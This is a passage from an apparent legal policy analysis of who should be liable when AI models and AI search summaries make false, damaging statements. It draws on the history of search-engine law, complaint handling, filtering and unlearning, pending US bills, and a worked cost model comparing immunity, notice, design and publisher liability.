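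The interim orders also came at similar intervals after launch. R.S., the businessman in that case, got his a little over a year after autocomplete launched in Germany. Verlagshaus24 got its order 14 months after AI Overviews launched there in March 2025. The Frankfurt court ruled against the plastic surgeons sooner, less than six months after the AI Overviews launch, but it decided that case on competition law.

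Judges haven't become much quicker at deciding cases either. Parker waited less than two years for his ruling and Walters waited 23 months. But the time between launch and lawsuit has shrunk, from six years in Parker's case to about six months in Walters's. If the delay in search law came mostly from a shortage of lawsuits, the law on language models has already avoided most of that delay.

A quick ruling may also settle very little. The Delaware judge took nine months to rule in Starbuck's case, including briefing that lasted until January and a hearing in March. She wrote that Google's motion did not require a "deep dive" into the new issues, and she decided it on established law and Delaware's lenient rules for complaints. *Bouck* produced a detailed ruling on Section 230, but the case ended on securities law grounds less than three months later.

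### Why search law was slow

Few of the early claimants had much money. Parker represented himself against Google, and most people in his position would not have sued. In *Google Spain*, Mario Costeja González avoided this problem by first complaining to the Spanish data protection authority, in March 2010. The authority ruled in July, and Google then had to challenge a public body in court.

Money is now less of an obstacle for some claimants. American injury lawyers usually take their fee from any award, so a family can sue without paying in advance, and the number of suits against OpenAI keeps growing. Wolf River Electric's claimed losses are large enough to justify a long libel case. Tarnbrook Roofing would find one harder to justify, because damages for a lost contract or two would barely cover the cost of discovery against Google. There is no sign yet of lawyers gathering small libel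 claims as they do injury claims.

Nine states have also sued OpenAI. Attorneys general have public funds and don't need to find an injured person willing to spend years in court. But they can settle too, and a settlement may change how a company behaves without setting a precedent. The states' claims concern how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT, so even a complete victory would leave most questions about libel open.

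Settlements badly slowed the development of search engine law, and they are at least as strong a cause of delay today. Many of the autocomplete claims settled, including Bettina Wulff's. More recently, Meta settled with Starbuck about four months after he sued, and Garcia's case settled 15 months after she filed it. A company has good reason to settle its weakest cases and fight the ones it expects to win, so the resulting rulings may favour it more than rulings on all the disputes would.

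Arbitration could keep many injured users' claims out of court. Terms of service often require users to bring disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision binds only the parties and often stays confidential. A company may struggle to enforce such a clause against a child or a child's parents. These clauses should hardly affect libel, because someone like Tarnbrook's owner agrees to nothing when a stranger asks a chatbot about his firm.

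Lower courts disagreed about search, sometimes within a single courthouse, as in Milan, and courts in Munich and Berlin now disagree about AI summaries. But judges have far more case law to draw on than judges in the early search cases had. The Munich court could start from two Federal Court judgments, so it did not have to decide from scratch whether a statement generated by software can count as the company's own. A court in Aachen adopted Munich's reasoning within four months.

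#### Products that change during the lawsuit

Search engines changed while courts were studying them. *Parker* concerned archived discussion posts, and by the time of *Marshall's Locksmith* the dispute was over pins on a map. Language models change faster. Google released Bard in March 2023 and merged it into Gemini in February 2024, 20 months before Starbuck filed suit. If his case reaches a jury, the model that produced the 22 statements will probably have been out of use for years.

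This creates a problem of proof that rarely arose in search cases. A snippet comes from a page, and the page or a stored copy can usually show what readers saw. A model may answer the same question differently an hour later, and the version that gave the first answer may no longer be running. Claimants therefore depend on screenshots and on the company's logs, which they can see only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. Starbuck's complaint is unclear about what Google's AI said between February 2024 and July 2025, and the judge had not seen the letters he sent to Google's legal department.

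Companies can also argue that a ruling about an old model has little bearing on the current one. This argument has some force on negligence, since a precaution that was impractical in 2023 may be routine in 2027. It has almost no force on the question of who published the statement, because replacing one version of Gemini with another doesn't change which company runs it.

### How long the courts would need on their own

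Adding the intervals from the search table to the date of the *Walters* judgment, May 2025, gives dates from 2027 to 2035, with a median of 2029. Five intervals are a poor basis for a forecast, particularly since they exclude the questions that no highest court ever answered. They still suggest that another full decade is closer to the slow end of the range than to its centre.

The law will probably settle faster in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice ruled 12 months after the appeal judgment in the autocomplete case and 16 months after the one in the case about links. At that pace, it could rule on the case from Hamm, where the appeal judgment came in May 2026, between May and September 2027, though perhaps only on unfair competition. The Verlagshaus24 dispute would take longer. R.S. took about three years to get from his interim order to the Federal Court of Justice, so a publisher that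 started an ordinary lawsuit now might have an answer in 2029 or 2030.

No single court can settle the matter in the United States. Defamation and negligence belong to state law, so fifty state supreme courts could each decide what a careful developer has to do or what legal effect a warning has. The US Supreme Court could rule on Section 230 and on constitutional limits such as actual malice, but not on those state-law questions. Starbuck still has to go through discovery, a possible trial and an appeal in Delaware. The August 2026 ruling on early appeals adds to the delay in California and the other western states. By late 2032, appellate courts will probably have ruled on whether generated text is third-party content but still have no common standard of care. For the United States, the prediction of a decade seems reasonable and may even be too short.

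### The shortcut through legislation

A legislature can act much faster. Congress enacted Section 230 within nine months of the judgment against Prodigy, and Australian legislation exempting search engines took effect less than two years after *Defteros*. But lawmakers don't always respond. Open Society Justice Initiative notes that Argentina's Supreme Court called on the country's congress in 2014 to regulate internet liability, and later Argentine cases have continued to apply the judges' own rule.

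In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI under national fault rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant proved a breach of a duty of care, a court could in certain cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The proposal covered damages claims generally, so it might have helped a business like Tarnbrook, which the new Product Liability Directive does not help. The Commission said in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. The directive would have made it easier to connect fault to harm, but it would not have settled whose statement an AI summary is, the question the Munich and Berlin judges faced.

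#### Bills in Washington

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on who pays for harm caused by a model's output. The bill most relevant to the injury cases is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* says it would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. The bill would define an AI system as a product, so courts would not have to decide that question, which took up much of the argument in *Garcia*.

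Under the bill described in Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General would have four years to sue. The bill would cover harm that happened before its enactment if the suit was filed afterwards. That would bring existing disputes under one rule straight away, but the law firm expects objections on due process grounds, and a constitutional challenge could easily use up the time saved.

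BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026, with no action recorded after the day it was introduced. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless it passes first, someone other than Durbin, who is retiring, will have to reintroduce it after 3 January 2027.

A newer proposal is meant to help people who never used the product. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the proposal as draft legislation. Tarnbrook's owner is such a third party, but the act would help him only if its final text counts damage to reputation as a harm.

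Hawley has also sought to establish liability for hacking by AI agents, though this would not help someone libelled by a chatbot. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the agents' operators and developers liable under civil and criminal law. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley planned to hold companies responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

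At the hearing on that subject, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old liability principles to new situations, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A good argument for doing so is that it would settle the law faster. Judges can extend negligence law to chatbots on their own, but they have to do it one precaution at a time. Strict liability would avoid most of the dispute over what a careful developer does.

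Other drafts would create a general duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*). Senate negotiators were working on a similar duty in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a duty would stop companies from arguing that they owe users nothing, much as OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn the victims of a shooting. Courts would still have to decide, case by case, what the duty requires.

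#### State laws and the attempt to override them

States have moved first. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Another lets people sue companion chatbot operators who break new safety rules, such as having a procedure for users who mention suicide. The first law is useful in almost any case about a model's output, including libel, but it only removes one defense, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

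The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws, an effect lawyers call preemption. Since libel and negligence are state law, a broad enough override could quickly settle liability in the companies' favour. According to the law firm Proskauer, the White House's framework of 20 March 2026 covered both preemption and liability protections, and the White House called on Congress to enact it by the end of the year.

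Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override them without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, are "impliedly preempted". EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt them. Colorado had already replaced its act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, so those lawsuits set no precedent.

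The main preemption bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, is narrow. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a first version by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte in June. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to committee the same day.

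The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws, which should include defamation and ordinary negligence, so Tarnbrook's claim would survive. In November Trahan proposed an even weaker form of preemption, which would leave in place any state law more protective than the federal one.

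#### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the bills they are preparing cover company liability, among other subjects. Some Republicans, especially Hawley, also want companies to be liable. But Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* warned in April that Senate procedure, lobbying and President Trump's veto would limit what a Democratic Congress could do. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

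Congress would therefore probably have to offer the companies something in return for a law, and they and the White House have asked for federal preemption. Such a trade is most likely where voters already see victims, as with children and chatbots. Libel has no comparable group of voters behind it. The 2023 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal to exclude generative AI from Section 230 would have answered one of the main questions about libel by generative AI in a few lines, but Congress let it lapse. If a compromise passes in 2027 or 2028, families of people who died after talking to a chatbot may have a federal rule years before libel plaintiffs do.

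## Which liability rule does the search experience favour for language models?

A court or legislature dealing with a model's false accusation has four main options. It can make the company immune, liable only after somebody complains, liable if it designed or ran the system carelessly, or liable as a publisher from the first time the accusation appears. Search companies have worked under the first two rules for decades, and courts have mostly refused to apply the other two to search. Nearly all of this experience concerns harm to reputation. It is less useful for injuries caused by a chatbot's advice, because a complaint usually comes too late to prevent them.

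### What the four rules did in search

American law makes online companies immune from liability for third-party content, and some Australian jurisdictions have adopted the same rule for automated search results. Kenneth Zeran and Colin O'Kroley recovered nothing under this rule. The companies they sued won early and fairly cheaply, and a complaint gave those companies no legal reason to remove an accurate page.

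Few scholars now want to extend this rule to models, and even Jess Miers has largely abandoned the idea. Eugene Volokh still takes the case for a new immunity seriously. In *The First Stab Theory*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that perhaps the strongest argument for it is that a model's answer can be a valuable first attempt at research. That argument fits a student who goes on to read the sources better than a customer who reads that a roofer is a fraudster and calls another firm. Immunity was also easier to defend for search engines, because the victim could sue the human author.

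Most other legal systems chose notice-based liability, and Volokh proposes a version of it for models. Notice-based liability let search companies show billions of results without reading them first. Victims could get a result removed and sometimes won damages, but usually only for harm that occurred after they complained. The effect on lawful speech depends on how companies handle complaints, which researchers have measured.

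Search offers little experience of liability for careless design. A search company could rarely have avoided listing another person's libel except by checking the whole web. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did consider what precautions Google could take over autocomplete, but it adopted a rule based on notice. The same reasoning might lead to a different result for an AI summary, because the company can check the summary against its sources before showing it.

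Publisher liability has the least history, because the highest courts in Argentina and Germany declined to hold search companies liable before a complaint. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want this rule for models. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), they argue that a company should answer for its AI's words as it would for those of a human writer it had hired. The history of search engine liability shows that judges were reluctant to adopt this rule, but it provides almost no evidence of what would have happened if they had.

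### What companies did with complaints

Judges in several countries feared that companies facing notice-based liability would remove whatever people complained about. The best test of this for personal reputation is Google's handling of delisting requests under European data protection law. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), written entirely by Google employees, analysed the requests Google received between May 2014 and May 2019. About 503,000 people and organisations asked Google to delist 3.2 million web addresses, and it agreed to delist 44.5% of them.

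Human reviewers made every delisting decision. The median decision took 85 days in the first two months and six days after January 2017. Reviewers agreed to delist 77.2% of the addresses submitted by minors, 46.5% of those submitted by other private individuals and 13.2% of those submitted by politicians and officials. They delisted news pages less often than social media pages. They granted no requests from companies, since the right belongs to individuals.

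According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the totals had grown to 1.73 million requests covering 6.8 million web addresses by 16 February 2025, and Google had delisted 51.3% of the addresses on which it had reached a decision. It was receiving nearly 4,000 requests a week.

Google clearly did not grant every removal request, but counting refusals overstates how often it defended a page on principle. Of the requests filed after reviewers began recording reasons in 2016, they rejected 25.8% because of the requester's mistakes, such as an incomplete address. Outsiders also can't tell how many decisions were wrong, because they can't see the pages and the evidence together.

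At least one decision was badly wrong. Google delisted 150 web addresses after a businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent it forged documents stating that a court had acquitted him. He later asked Google to delist reports of another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. Reviewers might never have discovered the forgery without this second request, which led them to re-examine what he had sent and restore the pages.

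Professional help also seems to matter. The thousand busiest requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management services, made up 0.2% of all requesters but obtained 23.4% of the delistings.

TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that rights holders, by contrast, sent Google Search copyright complaints about more than five billion web addresses in 2025, or close to 10,000 a minute. Google removed about 54% of them. Another 35% weren't in its index, so it blocked them in advance, and 8% were duplicates. It took no action on the remaining 3% or so. One company, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of the addresses. Software almost certainly sends and processes most of these complaints.

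Microsoft's search engine, Bing, refuses even fewer removal requests. *Copyright Content Removal Requests* covers 254.7 million addresses that people asked Bing to remove in the first half of 2026, and Bing accepted 99.71%. That figure makes the senders' requests look somewhat better than they were, because it leaves out notices that Microsoft had already screened out as defective.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) is the main study of how many of these removals are mistakes. For the part on Google Search, the researchers closely examined a representative sample of 1,800 requests from the 108 million sent during six months of 2013, according to a summary of *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015). TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that in 4.2% of the sample, the work wasn't on the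 page the sender had identified. That would be about 4.5 million requests across the full 108 million. Altogether, 28.4% of the sample had some feature that raised clear doubts about the requests' validity.

A doubtful notice may still lead to a correct removal. In a related paper, Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) found that automated notices mostly had problems identifying the work, while notices from smaller rights holders more often rested on a weak claim. According to a commentary from Nova Southeastern University, news reports also wrongly applied the 28% figure to all takedown requests, although Google dominated the data.

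Some senders weren't really concerned about copyright. A document on the American Bar Association's website, apparently Google's own account, describes a doctor who claimed copyright in his signature to have a document about the suspension of his medical licence removed. A Ukrainian politician complained about the use of his picture in articles that criticised him. Such people may choose copyright because, in the United States, a complaint about reputation creates no duty to act.

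Companies therefore refused about half of the delisting requests and only a few per cent of the copyright notices. The law probably explains part of this gap, because a company that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its safe harbour. Many copyright notices also concern obvious piracy sites, and nobody could read five billion of them. A complaint that a model has invented a conviction is much more like a delisting request than a copyright notice. Few people would send one, each would depend on facts about one person, and a reviewer could check the evidence.

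### Why a complaint achieves less against a model

Google can remove a link from its search results. A language model has no stored sentence about Tarnbrook's owner to delete, so the company behind it has to prevent the model from repeating the accusation in different words.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh suggests that an AI company keep a table of assertions it knows to be false and check the model's answers against the table before users see them. He calls this "notice-and-blocking". A company that received a well-supported complaint that an accusation was false, and didn't take reasonable steps to block it, would be publishing the accusation knowingly or recklessly.

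He concedes that such a filter would miss some versions of the accusation and block some innocent sentences. But most of the damage comes from people who just ask about a name, rather than the few who try to get around a filter and probably know the result is unreliable. He also thinks the company should have to prove that filtering is impossible. He suggests it would be odd if a firm that could build a system scoring near the 90th percentile on a bar exam couldn't check whether an answer links one person's name to an embezzlement conviction. This point is stronger now than when he made it in 2023, because current models can judge whether two differently worded sentences make the same accusation.

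In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) are less optimistic about filters. They describe how Alexander Hanff discovered that ChatGPT was giving users false reports of his death. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and it apparently responded by blocking his name. Hanff thought this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete the models, which it doesn't seem to have done.

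A block on an exact name is easy to build, but it wouldn't catch a description such as "the man who runs Tarnbrook Roofing". It also removes everyone else with that name from the model's answers, even if only one person complained. Binns and Edwards mention Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert whom an AI system confused with a convicted terrorist of the same name. Blocking the name would stop the libel but also hide accurate information about both men.

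Blocking the word "Tarnbrook" would also hide the other roofer's conviction, so his next customer would not be warned. Blocking can even hurt the person who complained. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal in which he had been a whistleblower. Blocking his name would remove the accusation, but also the credit for his whistleblowing. It would be better to block only the accusation, though this requires a more capable filter.

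For answers based on retrieval, the company can also correct what the model reads by excluding a page that contains a lie or adding a reliable record. Neither step helps if the pages were right and the model combined them wrongly, as in the summary about Tarnbrook. Binns and Edwards cite a 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools still produced false statements fairly often despite retrieving documents.

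The company can also change the model itself. Retraining without the offending text is thorough but expensive. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of particular documents at a lower cost, but they tend to make the model worse at other things, and the damage grows as the company removes more. Binns and Edwards expect a serious loss of quality if requests reach the hundreds of thousands, though this is a rough estimate because researchers had mostly tested unlearning on documents, not people. They think it would work best for somebody who appears online often enough for the model to have learned about them, but not so often that the company would have to remove a great deal.

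Unlearning also depends on the model having learned the error from its training data. If a model guessed that Tarnbrook's owner went to prison, no document caused the error, so there is none to remove.

Another technique, called editing, changes a specific association inside the model. Meng and colleagues showed that they could find and change the numbers that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The change held when they reworded the question. They later reported inserting tens of thousands of facts, though each batch can affect unrelated answers. Editing suits a wrong date of birth. It is less obvious how to insert the fact that a roofer has never committed a crime, or facts about everything else he has not done.

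Binns and Edwards judged in December 2024 that unlearning and editing were both at an early stage. At that time, companies offered at most filters.

None of these methods removes model output that has already been published elsewhere. Binns found a website quoting him on whether an AI version of Hagrid could replace the actor in future Harry Potter films. He had never said the words, and the site named the wrong university as his employer. He assumes that a language model wrote the quotation. A filter in ChatGPT would leave that page online, where another company's model could cite it as a source.

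A complaint to a model company is therefore more like a request for continuing supervision than for removal. A sensible duty would require the company to block the accusation, test the block with differently worded questions, and act again if the accusation returned. Henderson and colleagues likewise think that notice fits persistent errors better than statements a model makes only once.

### How much accuracy would each rule buy?

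The rules also differ in how much they encourage a company to prevent errors before anyone complains.

Suppose a company's AI summaries answer a billion queries a year about named people and small businesses, and one answer in 100,000 contains a false and damaging accusation. That is 10,000 such answers a year. Suppose also that there are 1,000 victims, each the subject of ten of these answers, and that the average loss per answer is $2,000, though most would do no harm and a few would lose the victim a contract. The total harm is then $20 million a year.

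An automated check of accusations against their sources would prevent 80% of this harm, or $16 million. The check is worth having if it costs less than that, ignoring for now any accurate answers it suppresses. But the company will compare the cost with its own savings. If it must pay for a share *s* of the harm, it will buy the check only if

cost < *s* × 0.8 × (number of answers) × (error rate) × (harm per error).

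Under immunity, *s* is zero. The company might still buy the check to keep its users' trust, but liability gives it no reason to.

Under notice-based liability, the company can instead avoid paying by handling complaints. Suppose one victim in five discovers the accusation and complains, on average after five of the ten displays. The company then receives 200 valid complaints. If it also receives 200 unfounded ones, and each of the 400 costs $250 to review, it spends $100,000 a year. Even if every block works perfectly, handling complaints prevents only $2 million of the harm, and the victims bear the other $18 million. The source check would prevent 160 valid complaints, saving the company only $40,000 in review costs.

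Under a design rule, a company that omitted a reasonable check would pay for the harm the check would have prevented. Under publisher liability, it would pay for all the harm, with or without the check. If every victim recovered in full, both rules would make the company willing to spend up to $16 million on the check. In practice, many victims never find out or can't afford to sue. The last column of the table assumes that victims recover 10% of their losses if they have to prove carelessness and 30% if they don't.

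| Rule | Most the company would pay for the check if every victim recovered | Most it would pay if few victims recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $0 |
| Liability after notice | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Liability for careless design | $16 million | $1.6 million |
| Publisher liability | $16 million | $4.8 million |

Suppose the check costs $5 million. It would prevent more than three times that much harm, but at these recovery rates the company wouldn't buy it under any of the four rules. Under publisher liability, the company would buy it if the error rate rose slightly, to about one in 96,000. The rate would have to reach one in 32,000 under the design rule and one in 800 under notice-based liability, when the harm would be $2.5 billion a year. Under the publisher and design rules, doubling the number of queries or the harm per error has the same effect as doubling the error rate.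 Under notice-based liability, a higher harm per error makes no difference, because the cost of reviewing a complaint stays the same.

These numbers are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured how often AI summaries libel people. Schneier and Sanders calculate a much larger figure, 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, by combining tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI summaries with more than five trillion searches a year. Their figure assumes that every search produces a summary, and it doesn't measure harm. At $2,000 each, those errors would cost far more in a year than the whole world produces, so nearly all of them must be harmless, as Schneier and Sanders recognise.

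The example suggests that how a court classifies the company may matter less than whether victims can discover the error, prove it and afford to sue. The check still leaves $4 million of harm a year. Victims bear that loss under the design rule, while the company bears it under publisher liability if victims recover all their losses. In that case, the company would stop answering questions about small businesses if those answers earned it less than the cost of the check plus the $4 million.

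### Would companies just stop answering?

Schneier and Sanders accept that some products would disappear, because companies might not be able to run AI lawyers, doctors or media influencers at a profit if they were liable for their output. "We're OK with this outcome," they write. Their best argument is about fairness to people who do the same work. If a company is liable for what its human writers produce but not for what its software produces, the law gives it a financial incentive to replace the writers.

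In the United States, the comparison with human writers supports giving AI companies a duty of care, not liability for every false sentence, because an American newspaper generally isn't liable for an error unless somebody was at fault. The comparison better supports the stricter rule in Canada, where a newspaper may have to pay for an honest mistake.

Henderson and colleagues worry about the products that would remain. A company can't know in advance everything its model will write about someone, so the safest course is to build a model that writes only praise, or nothing about people at all. Such a model could leave out true information about a sexual predator. This would harm readers, who would never learn what they missed and would have nobody to sue.

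The source check in the example could have the same effect. Suppose it suppresses 2,000 true warnings a year, each of which would have saved a reader a $5,000 deposit. Readers would lose $10 million, and none of the four rules makes the company pay for that loss. Together with the check's $5 million cost, the loss would offset nearly all of its $16 million benefit.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* also warns that liability could hurt competition. Even weak claims are expensive to defend against, and juries may misjudge whether a safer design was possible. A company like OpenAI can pay for lawyers and cover its own losses, but a new rival may be unable to get insurance. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, a tort scholar, agrees with him that AI companies are more exposed to liability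 than search platforms but finds the prospect "in some ways less grim".

The best reply to all of them is that companies in other industries face the same pressure. Volokh himself notes that American law generally lets people sue over badly designed products despite the cost to innovation, on the theory that liability pushes companies towards designs that are both useful and safe. AI companies also earn money by answering questions, so they lose revenue when they don't answer. The risk of overcaution is greatest where an answer earns very little and an error costs a lot, as may well be the case for questions about six-person roofing firms.

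### New rules or old ones?

Henderson and colleagues want to change the law of fault so that a company is liable for a false statement only if it failed to use standard practices to reduce the risk. They think it makes no sense to look for a machine's state of mind. A company that followed recognised best practices would have a safe harbour. Their examples of such practices include restricting what models write on sensitive subjects and not relying on a purely generative model when a search engine claims to identify things on the internet.

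They also want to protect companies that use human feedback to correct their models, so that the law doesn't recreate the Prodigy problem.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the old rules are enough. He argues that defamation law has never required a human author, only publication and fault. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The phone company could be liable for the error even if nobody had meant to write it. Similarly, an AI company would be liable if a defective design produced the libel, or if it learned of the libel, had a chance to correct it, and kept publishing it.

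He distrusts special statutes because legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, large companies help to write the rules, and the rules then become outdated. This is a serious objection to a safe harbour for best practices. The 1998 copyright safe harbour illustrates the problem fairly well. It gave search companies predictable rules, but its drafters can hardly have expected software to send 10,000 addresses a minute.

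Dickinson's approach has its own weaknesses. American judges would have to work out the required precautions state by state. Henderson and colleagues think public figures will rarely be able to prove actual malice under existing law. And the main American search rule came from Congress, not from gradual development of the common law.

### Correction without a libel case

Binns and Edwards start from the premise that most victims want the accusation to stop. Libel law mainly offers damages, which are expensive to pursue and subject to different rules in each country. European data protection law gives people a right to have false personal data corrected or erased, and a regulator can enforce it for them.

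A company might reply, as Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024, that a model contains no personal data, only fragments of words and abstract numbers. Binns and Edwards answer that an encrypted file also looks meaningless until somebody decodes it. A model represents a name differently depending on the words around it, which is often enough to pick out one person. Their argument is convincing for people who appear in the training text, but they concede that the commissioner may be right about someone with no online presence, whose name the model has combined with a likely accusation.

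The stronger objection is that these rights may require a correction the company can't reliably make, and they don't protect businesses at all. European regulators had also been cautious. More than a year after they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, it had not issued final guidance, and its early suggestions included little more than explanations and disclaimers. Binns and Edwards themselves doubt that individual requests can solve the problem. They propose a public duty on companies not to spread invented statements through a lack of reasonable care, which amounts to a design rule that doesn't depend on a victim suing.

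### A complaint procedure and a narrow duty to check

The history of search engine liability best supports a duty to act on complaints. Courts with very different laws arrived at this duty, and Google's delisting system shows that a company can review millions of individual requests and refuse about half. The duty should not be limited to obvious falsehoods, for the reasons the Munich court gave. Volokh suggests a reasonable limit, which is that the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right when a credible source actually made the accusation and the victim disputes it. If no source made the accusation, the company has little excuse for letting its model keep making it. The forged acquittal is a reason to penalise people who submit false evidence.

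Such a procedure would do almost nothing for victims who never find out, and in the invented example they suffered most of the harm. This is the argument for adding a duty of care. The duty could be narrow, requiring the company to check that a source supports any accusation of crime or serious misconduct against a named private person or business before showing it. Keeping it narrow would limit companies' incentive to make their models avoid writing about people in general. We can't tell from the history of search engine liability whether such a duty would work.

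Under this combination, Tarnbrook Roofing could recover for contracts it lost before it knew about the summary, if it proved that a reasonable check would have caught the error. If a reasonable check would have missed the error, the firm would bear the loss. Schneier and Sanders would make Google pay in that case too. Their position is hardest to rebut there, because Google chose to publish the summary and Tarnbrook had no part in it.
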